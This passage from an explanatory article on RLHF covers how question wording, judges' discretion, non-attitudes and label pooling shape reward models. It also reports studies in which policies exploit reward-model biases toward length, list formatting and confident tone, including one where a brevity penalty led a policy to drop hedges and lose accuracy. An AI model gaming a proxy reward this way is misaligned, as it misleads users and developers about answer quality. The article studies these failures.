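In the spaceship game, training on partial return still had a strong effect, but training on regret had none. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing, but their average was only 2.4 on a seven-point scale, against 1.2 for the partial return group. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that the control group already followed regret 72.9% of the time, which left little room for training to increase it.

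### When only the question changes

The wording experiments are the closest to ordinary practice, since changing a sentence is easy. The wording "better immediate outcomes" moved people's answers towards partial return by about 10 percentage points, a statistically significant shift. The wording "better decision-making" had no detectable effect. The match with regret fell by about a point, although a measure that also accounts for the size of the differences improved slightly.

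When people were asked the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", their answers matched regret 69.9% of the time and partial return 54.8% of the time. The neutral question apparently already gets people to judge the decision, so explicitly asking them to do so adds little. A developer who asks the neutral question but trains with partial return is using a model that fits the answers less well than regret does.

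In the tunnel version, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people think about where the van ended up, and so move them towards change in expected return. It barely did that, but it made their choices significantly easier to predict from regret, which the question written for regret failed to do. The researchers had chosen the wordings in the earlier experiment by voting among themselves on a shortlist, and these results suggest that even specialists can't reliably guess how people will read a sentence. It would be better to test several wordings on judges to see which one works.

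Reward models trained on the answers to "better decision-making" led to near-optimal driving more often in the ordinary game, even though people's choices had hardly changed. This could be chance, because with nine people per group, one or two unusual judges can change a result. The statistical tests also treated each person's judgements as independent of one another, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants in the main wording experiment for poor understanding or inattention, so the results describe the minority who understood the game well. A real labelling team may be less careful.

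### One answer at a time

These results come from grid worlds whose payoffs the researchers had taught to all participants. When a judge compares two answers from a language model, each answer usually counts as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the differences between the choice models largely disappear in this case, and they expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer sequences of decisions.

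Knox and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that partial return and regret lead to the same training procedure when there is only a single step. Under partial return, the developer has to assume that the rest of the conversation doesn't matter, because training treats each reply as if nothing came after it. Under regret, the developer doesn't need that assumption, because the judge already considered the rest of the conversation when choosing the reply.

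The same training procedure will fit a reward model to whatever criterion the judge had in mind. Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter to a friend whose father has died. One reply is a complete but generic letter, and the other asks what the father was like. A judge who is asked "Which reply has the better immediate outcome?" will probably choose the letter, while one who is asked "Which reply is the better decision?" may well choose the reply that asks about the father, because the next reply can then be a much better letter. A reward model trained on the first judge's choices would learn to favour answering at once, and one trained on the second's would learn to favour asking first. The van experiments make this plausible but don't test it on text.

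### Instructions that rank the criteria

When judges evaluate text, most of the wording is in the instructions rather than the on-screen question. Instructions can tell a judge which quality to prioritize when two conflict, and changing that priority can reverse the verdict.

In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks which vitamin cures a cold, and one answer recommends a vitamin and a dose while the other explains that no vitamin cures a cold. A contractor following the training instructions has some reason to choose the first answer, at least if it seems more useful, but should choose the second under the evaluation instructions. The reward model learns only from the training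 labels, so a team can optimise for one standard and report results on another.

Pooling data from before and after such a change causes a different problem. Suppose judges followed their instructions perfectly, and 700 comparisons like this one favoured the useful-sounding but false answer before the change, while 300 favoured the truthful one after it. The best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(700/300) = 0.85$ in favour of the false answer. The reward model therefore predicts that 70% of judges prefer it, although every judge was applying a firm rule. If developers recorded which version of the instructions each judge read, they can at least separate the two sets or relabel the old one.

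### What the instructions leave open

No set of instructions covers every pair of outputs. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom this leaves judges to decide which behaviour better fits the goals and principles they were given. They compare it to the discretion of a court judge who has to apply abstract law to a case that its drafters didn't foresee.

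A judge might compare two condolence letters using the principles "be honest" and "be kind". If one letter is both more honest and kinder, a judge who follows the principles must choose it. If one is more honest and the other is kinder, the judge has to rank the principles, and if the letters are equal on both, the principles don't help. A judge might also choose the letter that is worse on both counts. Buyl and colleagues propose measures meant to show how much freedom judges have, which principles they put first, and when they go against the principles arbitrarily.

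They applied these measures to hh-rlhf, a public dataset containing the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about safety. In both, they found that judges had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily. A reward model trained on such data learns an order of priorities that nobody wrote down, and that perhaps no single judge would accept, since different judges can settle the same conflict in different ways.

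However, a verdict can look arbitrary only because the list of principles is incomplete. A judge may reject the kinder and more honest of two letters because it is far too long, which looks arbitrary if no principle mentions length. The software developers in Shankar and colleagues' study kept discovering criteria like this while marking outputs. Longer instructions would reduce discretion, but they would also require judges to ignore some of the reactions that RLHF is supposed to collect. It seems safer to ask judges for a short reason when they depart from the stated principles, and to revise the principles if the same reason keeps coming up.

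### Judges who know that they are teaching

People can answer a different question from the one they were asked, even when the wording is clear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two studies by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024, 2025) in which people often changed their answers when they believed the answers would affect what a system learned. Some went against their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

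A judge may therefore answer "Which letter do you prefer?" and "Which letter should a model learn to write?" differently. They might like a letter with a dark joke in it but still reject it because they think a machine shouldn't joke with the bereaved. The answer to the second question may well be more useful for training, but it expresses the judge's view of how machines ought to behave, which developers may not want to treat as evidence of what users like. ChatGPT users who pick one of two replies to get on with their work are probably thinking less about training than contractors are, so combining the two groups' choices could mix answers to both questions. Stating the intended question in the instructions would help, though a judge who knows the choices will be used for training may still answer the other one.

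### How good does the judge think the model is?

Regret compares each action with what a perfect agent would go on to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that judges may have a less capable agent in mind. In their example, a perfect driver should take a short road along the edge of a cliff, but a clumsy driver should take a longer road well away from it.

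Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cliff road saves time worth 10 and a fall does harm worth 1,000. If the car never falls, the cliff road is better by 10. If it falls 2% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 compared with the safe road. The break-even point is a chance of falling of about 1%. Now suppose two judges watch the same clip, in which the car takes the cliff road and stays on it. Even if they agree about the value of time and the harm of a fall, they will give opposite answers if one expects a 0.5% chance of falling and the other expects 2%.

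Their choice model keeps the logistic form of regret but replaces the perfect agent with the one that the judge imagines:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A^{\text{belief}}(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t A^{\text{belief}}(\sigma_{2,t})\Big)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the clips, and $A^{\text{belief}}$ is how much better or worse each action is than the imagined agent's usual behaviour, assuming that this agent takes over afterwards. (The original also allows for discounting and for noisier or steadier judges.)

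In a study with human judges, Dandekar and colleagues found that beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected which clip people preferred, and that simple priming could change those beliefs. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake. The best policies usually came from beliefs close to the ideal, defined as the beliefs that lead to the best policy obtainable from the available pairs. The researchers also prove, in a simplified setting, a limit on how much a wrong belief can reduce performance. Judges should assume a perfect agent when judgements are unlimited and error-free and the policy can learn any behaviour, but real projects meet neither condition.

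Instructions therefore also need to cover the model's error rate. A judge comparing a reply that states a drug dose with one that refers the user to a pharmacist needs some idea of how often the model gets doses wrong. If the instructions don't say, each judge will guess, perhaps from experience with another chatbot, and the reward model will treat differences between their guesses as differences in what they value. Developers could tell judges the current error rate, but the rate that matters is the one after training, which nobody has measured yet when the judges compare replies.

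## Do the answers express preferences that the judges hold?

The choice models so far all assume that the judge has a preference to report, though they differ on what the judge means by "better". But people also answer questions they have no view on, especially when the form has no option for saying so. These answers can't be distinguished from the others during training.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens often enough to undermine much of current RLHF, especially when the judgements concern values. They borrow three ideas from research on surveys and decision-making.

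A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no opinion on the matter. Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggests that many of them had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, an idea Slovic set out in 1995. One sign of construction is that people choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate. Another is that preferences can reverse between ratings and comparisons. Judges can also hold firm preferences but interpret the criterion differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one judge, comforting to a second and practical to a third.

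A developer should discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask the question more carefully where judges construct their preferences, and rewrite the instructions where judges read a word differently. Asking the same question twice can expose the first two problems but not the third, because a judge who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer both times. To detect the third, the developer has to ask judges what they took the word to mean or compare patterns of answers across groups.

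### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Most preference datasets don't allow even the simple check, because the same judge rarely sees the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two public datasets that do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people who talked to 21 language models and rated the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the score to the judges. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people who scored the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. These judges saw only the prompts, not any model's answers.

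Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets for pairs of near-identical items rated by the same judge. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, and found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. For each case they noted what kind of content it was, how good the answer was, how the scores were spread, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They used these notes to sort the cases into four classes.

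| Class | Cases | Example | Scores from one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's own sentence | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement with a user's opinion of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

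They reason that no one's view of a routine greeting could produce scores across the whole scale. But a judge could reasonably see the answer about Kanye West as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. A judge who gives 47 to a reply that only repeats the question has probably not read the reply.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but some of its prompts are much the same request in different words. Two of them are about how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One judge scored the first version 100 and the second 0. Across all the judges who rated both, the average score was 79.6 for the first and 64.7 for the second.

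### How much of this is inconsistency?

The headline percentages include many pairs in which a careful judge should have given the two answers different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers. Nearly all the others had the same prompt but different answers.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. The 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven. For example, one prompt asks what personal details a school keeps on its pupils, while the other asks only how it records grades. The three pairs that they considered equivalent give a better estimate: 16.7% of judges' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This share ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about bank executives to 24% for the reactor prompts. That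 is still a lot, but the estimate rests on three pairs and on one researcher's opinion that the wording made no difference to the harm.

The 44 exact repeats show that large inconsistencies happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the sample included only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Some repeats may also have been scored on the same occasion, since after the first turn of a conversation PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side, and both could have been the same stock reply. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledged that a slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

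The classification is partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they had decided that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about them. Inattention would explain the scores for "Hello" just as well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies also occur among judges who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and the wording, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain. But only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, where they argue judges are least reliable.

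### Filtering out the inconsistent judges

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each judge and theme, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the judge's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the judge's ratings, drawn at random}}$$

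A value near 1 means that the judge's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the judges rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Because less consistent judges tended to be more lenient, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise.

The ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency, however, because prompts within a theme can deserve different scores. Five prompts about self-harm might range from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. A careful judge might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while a judge who reacts only to the topic would give all five 90 and have an inconsistency of zero. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm, so careful judges are likely to be counted as inconsistent. The more "consistent" judges may be stricter because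 they treat everything on an alarming topic as harmful.

The researchers then simulated a small labelling team by repeatedly drawing five judges for each prompt and labelling the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the judges, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed the labels of 11.

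The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent judges flips 18.6% of majority labels, but it flipped the labels of only 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Removing the consistent judges flipped 11. The reported figure may come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Many of the prompts were also borderline by design, so even two random panels of five would sometimes disagree, and the researchers don't report how often. They also didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

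Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer who wanted to filter out inconsistent judges would have to test them on the job.

### The same judges two years later

PRISM's own judges provide some evidence that stated preferences are stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them two years later and showed them the statements they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. Of these judges, 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and 46.8% edited their statement when given the chance, but the edits were mostly small.

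Their judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. Each person talked to four models, then ranked and rated the conversations in the same sitting. The model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest 68.8% of the time, compared with about 25% if they had guessed. People with no preferences would not agree with themselves this often, but their preferences may still depend considerably on how the question is asked.

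Non-attitudes may also be less of a problem for ordinary RLHF than much of the evidence suggests. The PRISM and PluriHarms analyses are of ratings, and a judge's use of a slider can change while they still rank the outputs in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than stating an abstract preference, and that many judgements of clear differences in quality are probably stable.

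### Would a better noise model be enough?

Statisticians have long had ways to deal with unreliable judges. One is to give each judge $j$ a reliability $k_j$ in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k_j\,(r(x,A) - r(x,B))\big)$$

A judge who clicks at random gets a $k_j$ near zero, so their answers hardly affect the rewards. On this view, non-attitudes are one more kind of noise, and the field already has the tools to handle them.

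How well comparisons capture judges' preferences depends on what judges do when they have no view. Suppose 100 judges compare a short letter with a long one. Seventy have a view, and 42 of those prefer the short letter. If the other 30 split evenly, the short letter wins 57 to 43. The reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.28, but the ranking is still correct. If all 30 choose the long letter because it seems to have taken more work, the long letter wins 58 to 42, and hiring more judges of the same kind won't change that. Estimating each judge's reliability may increase the error, because judges who always choose the longer letter are predictable and so look reliable. They would also pass a test that showed them the same pair twice. To detect them, a developer would have to vary the length of the letters and keep everything else the same.

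In a related reply, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer noise models are available, and that a judge who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is often worth training on. But their best argument is that a noise model puts every kind of bad answer on a single scale, when an answer that carries no information needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. They add that inconsistent judges lean towards leniency, which symmetric noise can't explain, but that point depends on the questionable ratio.

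The practical proposal is for developers to show judges a few repeated items, reworded items and pairs in swapped order, and use the results to decide which answers to trust.

### When judges disagree for reasons nobody recorded

Even if every judge has a firm preference, pooling their answers can produce a reward model that represents none of them. Suppose 100 judges compare three condolence letters. One letter offers religious comfort, one is plain and warm, and one is a stock message. Sixty judges are religious and rank the letters, from best to worst, religious, plain, stock. The other forty rank them plain, stock, religious. The data don't record who is religious, so the reward model is trained only on pooled comparisons, in which the religious letter beats each of the others 60% of the time and the plain letter always beats the stock one.

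The Bradley-Terry model has to give each letter one number. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of judges who prefer letter $i$ to letter $j$, and every pair appears equally often, the loss is lowest when every letter satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the letter's *Borda count* per judge. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. The left-hand side is larger for a letter with a higher reward, so a reward model that can fit each letter separately must rank the letters by Borda count.

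Here the plain letter has a count of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, the religious letter 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the stock letter 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. The fitted rewards are about 1.55, 1.24 and 0. The plain letter ranks first, although 60 of the 100 judges prefer the religious letter.

That may be a good compromise, since no judge ranks the plain letter last. But nobody chose this voting rule, and the outcome depends on which letters happened to be in the data. If the developer drops the stock letter, which nobody wanted to send, only the 60–40 comparison remains and the religious letter wins.

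Ghafouri and colleagues mention one response to this problem, a *distributional* reward model, which gives each output a range of possible rewards. They cite work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) on "hidden context", meaning whatever affects judgements but isn't in the data. With such a model, the religious letter in the example could have a reward of 10 with 60% probability and −10 with 40%, while the plain letter has 5 and the stock letter 0. The table compares the predictions.

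| Comparison | Judges' choices | One reward per letter | A range for the religious letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious over plain | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Religious over stock | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Plain over stock | 100% | 82% | 99% |

The religious letter's 60% win rate is the clue in the data, because it stays the same whether the rival letter is good or poor. A range of rewards, unlike a single number, also lets the developer choose which reward to train on. Training on either the average reward (2 for the religious letter) or the worst likely reward (−10) would favour the plain letter. A developer who knew that a user was religious could ask a different question.

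A distributional model doesn't explain why the answers vary. If all 100 judges had no opinion about religion in letters, and each chose the religious letter 60% of the time, the pooled data would look the same as if 60 judges always chose it and 40 never did. Distinguishing disagreement between judges from indecision within each judge requires several answers from the same judge and a record of who gave them.

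With such records, a developer can also train a model for each person. Kirk and colleagues did this with the PRISM ratings, and also trained one model on everyone's ratings pooled. When the judges returned, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than the model it started from, and their own personalised model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one. Their rankings showed no significant difference between the pooled and personalised models. People may mostly want the same things, or each person's ratings may have been too few and too noisy to reveal much about that person.

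### A survey and a rulebook

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a mixture of two older practices. It resembles survey research in collecting and combining people's judgements, and content moderation in using the result to determine what a system may produce. They examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, paying particular attention to how companies select and instruct judges.

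D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that RLHF falls short of established standards when judged as a survey. A survey researcher would have to show that a question measures what it is supposed to measure, say which population the respondents represent, and justify how the answers are combined and interpreted. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, for instance, were not a sample of its users. Viewed as content moderation, RLHF builds a company's rules into the model, where outsiders have difficulty examining them. D'Alonzo and colleagues say that companies disclose too little for anyone to evaluate properly whose values a deployed system reflects.

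Moderation and surveys also call for different instructions. Moderators should apply the rulebook whatever they personally think, so detailed instructions and high agreement are good signs. Survey respondents should say what they think, and telling them what counts as a good answer would bias the results. For this reason, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gave PRISM's judges no such guidelines, whereas Ouyang and colleagues told theirs which quality to put first.

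### Whose judgement is it?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons why a judge's answer should count. Under *extension*, judges stand in for the designers, who don't have time to assess every output. Under *evidence*, judges help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, judges have a right to decide, much as a legislature does, even if the designers disagree.

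The table applies this to an output on which judges split 60–40. The questions are Coyne's examples.

| Role | Who should judge | A question that suits the role | What the split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Some judges have misread the designers, who can overrule any of them |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Some judges are wrong, and the majority is more likely to be right |
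| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The community may be divided, so the percentage is worth keeping |
| Authority | A random or representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to accept | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The group has voted, and a fair rule such as majority vote should settle it |

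Taking the majority answer makes sense for facts. If each of 101 judges is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. It makes less sense for community opinion, because it records a 60–40 split as if it were unanimous and loses the division of opinion that the judges were there to measure. Checking how often judges agree is useful for extension and for facts, but Coyne considers it inappropriate for the other two, where people may properly disagree. Checking the judges' answers against the designers' own suits only extension.

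How much a missing preference matters also depends on the judge's role. Non-attitudes are a much more serious objection to RLHF as a poll or a vote than to RLHF as a way of applying rules. A judge who has no feelings about religious letters can still apply a company's policy on them, or notice that a letter gets the dead man's name wrong. But if the judge is supposed to represent the public, an answer with no opinion behind it gives a false picture of public opinion or amounts to a random vote.

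Coyne recommends splitting judging into separate dimensions and choosing the judges' role in each. For condolence letters, trained staff could check compliance with company policy, people with the family's details could check the facts, and a representative sample could decide whether a letter should mention heaven when nobody has said what the family believes. If judges are asked only which letter is better, each has to choose a role, and the data don't record which one they chose.

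## How can judges assess an output that is long or has many qualities?

When a judge picks one of two condolence letters, the choice has only two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the letters are. But the letters may differ on ten qualities, such as accuracy, warmth and length. If each quality can favour either letter, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of differences, and the reward model has to infer which differences led to the judge's choice.

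### One set of verdicts, two rewards

Suppose families send in facts about the person who died, and the model works them into letters. In the training data, every letter happens to contain one correct fact for every 50 words.

| Pair | Preferred letter | Rejected letter | Difference in correct facts | Difference in words ÷ 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 facts, 200 words | 2 facts, 100 words | 2 | 2 |
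| 2 | 5 facts, 250 words | 4 facts, 200 words | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 facts, 150 words | 1 fact, 50 words | 2 | 2 |

One possible reward counts the correct facts, and another divides the number of words by 50. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both predict that judges choose the preferred letter 88%, 73% and 88% of the time, so they have the same loss. Any weighted average of the two fits equally well, and more comparisons like these wouldn't distinguish them. Training a policy would quickly show the difference, because under the second reward a 500-word letter with no correct facts scores 10, more than any letter in the table.

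Real data include some pairs in which the shorter letter is more accurate, and what the reward model learns then depends on how judges handle those pairs. Suppose 95% of judges choose a letter that is both longer and more accurate, but only 60% choose the accurate letter when it is the shorter one. Writing $a$ for the reward from greater accuracy and $l$ for the reward from greater length, the best fit satisfies

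$$a + l = \ln(95/5) = 2.94 \qquad a - l = \ln(60/40) = 0.41$$

which gives $a = 1.67$ and $l = 1.27$. Length ends up worth three quarters as much as accuracy. The judges needn't value length for its own sake. They may just take it as a sign of care when checking the facts is too much work. But the policy can add words far more easily than it can add correct facts.

### Confident answers look accurate

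In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which qualities an overall score captures. One group of online workers scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each output for ten kinds of error. The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them from four language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the text in the prompt lowered it much less.

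Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
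| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 per style if spread evenly, so the true difference between cautious and assertive answers is uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

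Asking workers to rate accuracy separately doesn't guarantee that their ratings measure accuracy. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to treat confident answers as accurate. Overall scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though this may be partly because good answers tend to sound more confident.

### How a slight preference for length grows

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer outputs. They sorted outputs from before and after training into groups of similar length, then measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also reran RLHF with a reward that measured only how close an output came to a target length. The win rates below are against the starting policy.

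| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Share of the reward gain that remains at similar length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated with a language model | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the reward gain came from longer answers, with average length rising from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). AI judges supplied the win rates and may favour length themselves, but that bias can't fully explain the results. The policy trained on length alone wrote WebGPT answers averaging only 118 tokens, yet it beat the starting policy more often than the longest of eight answers from the starting policy did. Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides length.

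The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although the preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, the correlation fell to −0.13. Accuracy on unseen comparisons also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing. Some of that loss may come from having fewer comparisons, but the reward model had apparently learned little from the human judgements beyond a preference for longer answers.

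Judges also tend to prefer structured formatting. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. They then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Reward models and AI judges preferred the structured versions up to 89.5% of the time.

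Most people also preferred those structured versions, so the reward models' preference for them was largely correct. The models did much worse with jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from the majority of three human judges on more than half of the pairs. A preference for a visible feature is a fault only when the feature no longer accompanies what people want, and the original comparisons may contain few such cases.

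It takes very few misleading examples to create such a preference. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs of answers to a clean dataset. Both answers in each pair had the same words, but the label favoured the one in bold or in list form. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. A standard reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. These pairs have an unusually strong effect because the answers differ only in format, so the reward model can fit the label only by favouring that format.

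### Corrections that move the problem

Many current reward models no longer favour long answers, and some are now biased against them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded, and so sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

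All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When a correct answer began with that phrase, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Nobody has traced this preference for confidence to particular judges, but models would learn it from the data of judges who trust confident answers.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct these faults inside the reward model. To find the part of its internal state that tracks padding, they took the average state for padded answers and subtracted the average for concise ones. They then removed that part before the model calculated its score. This sharply reduced the effects of length and hedging without noticeably lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. The method didn't work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

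Retraining on corrected examples has partly worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost, and disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement is unavoidable because a majority of three judges can be wrong. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports two corrections that brought the preference for bold text and lists close to 50%. Filtering out the misleading pairs reduced the preference less and lowered the reward model's general accuracy.

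These tests mostly use fixed sets of outputs, while training moves a policy toward new outputs that score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for every token. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels.

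Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to pressure shifting from one feature to another. Hedges take up words and lower the reward model's score, so a policy trained to be brief drops them first. This explains the confidence well. Accuracy could also have fallen for the simpler reason that a shorter answer leaves the model less room to work out the correct answer.

They also retested a published correction that adjusts scores for length. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But a policy selects among answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers on general requests, while all five favoured longer ones on mathematics.

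Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than shifted it. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can distinguish the two, even if the tester knows the true reward. Developers have to train a policy against the corrected reward, or use that reward to choose among new outputs, and measure what else changes. Even then, they can detect changes only in the features they measure. It would help to collect judgements that explain more from the start.

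### Judging smaller pieces

Judges can provide more information by assessing an output in smaller pieces. If a judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each of a letter's six paragraphs, the reward model receives up to six bits, each tied to a specific paragraph.

Christiano and colleagues examined this trade-off with video in 2017 and found that comparing longer clips was more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Cutting clips below one or two seconds saved little time, because the judge still had to work out what was happening. So the researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time still grew in proportion to length.

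Text and code have the same fixed overhead, and it can be much larger. Suppose a coding agent fails at a task after 20 steps because of a single bad step. Marking the run as a failure doesn't show which step was bad, and naming that step provides $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ more bits. But a judge may need only a minute to see that the finished program crashes, while checking 20 steps at two minutes each takes 40 minutes and probably requires a programmer.

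A step can also look wrong out of context. Deleting a folder seems reckless unless the judge knows that the agent copied it five steps earlier. The judge therefore needs the history even to assess one step, so splitting a long run reduces how much they have to judge more than how much they have to read.

Judges can instead read the whole output and mark the places that matter. If a letter gives the widow's name as Anna when it is Hannah, the judge would highlight the name and label it a factual error. Training can then penalise only those words, whereas a low score for the whole letter also counts against its good sentences. Judges could mark images in the same way, for example by circling a hand with six fingers. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2023) that combined detailed criteria with scores for individual spans of text.

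Marking the faulty text in an output works best when the fault is in one place. If the output lacks an apology it should have included, the judge has no words to highlight. If the second paragraph contradicts the fifth, the judge has to choose which to mark, and judges who agree about the fault may mark different paragraphs.

### One quality at a time

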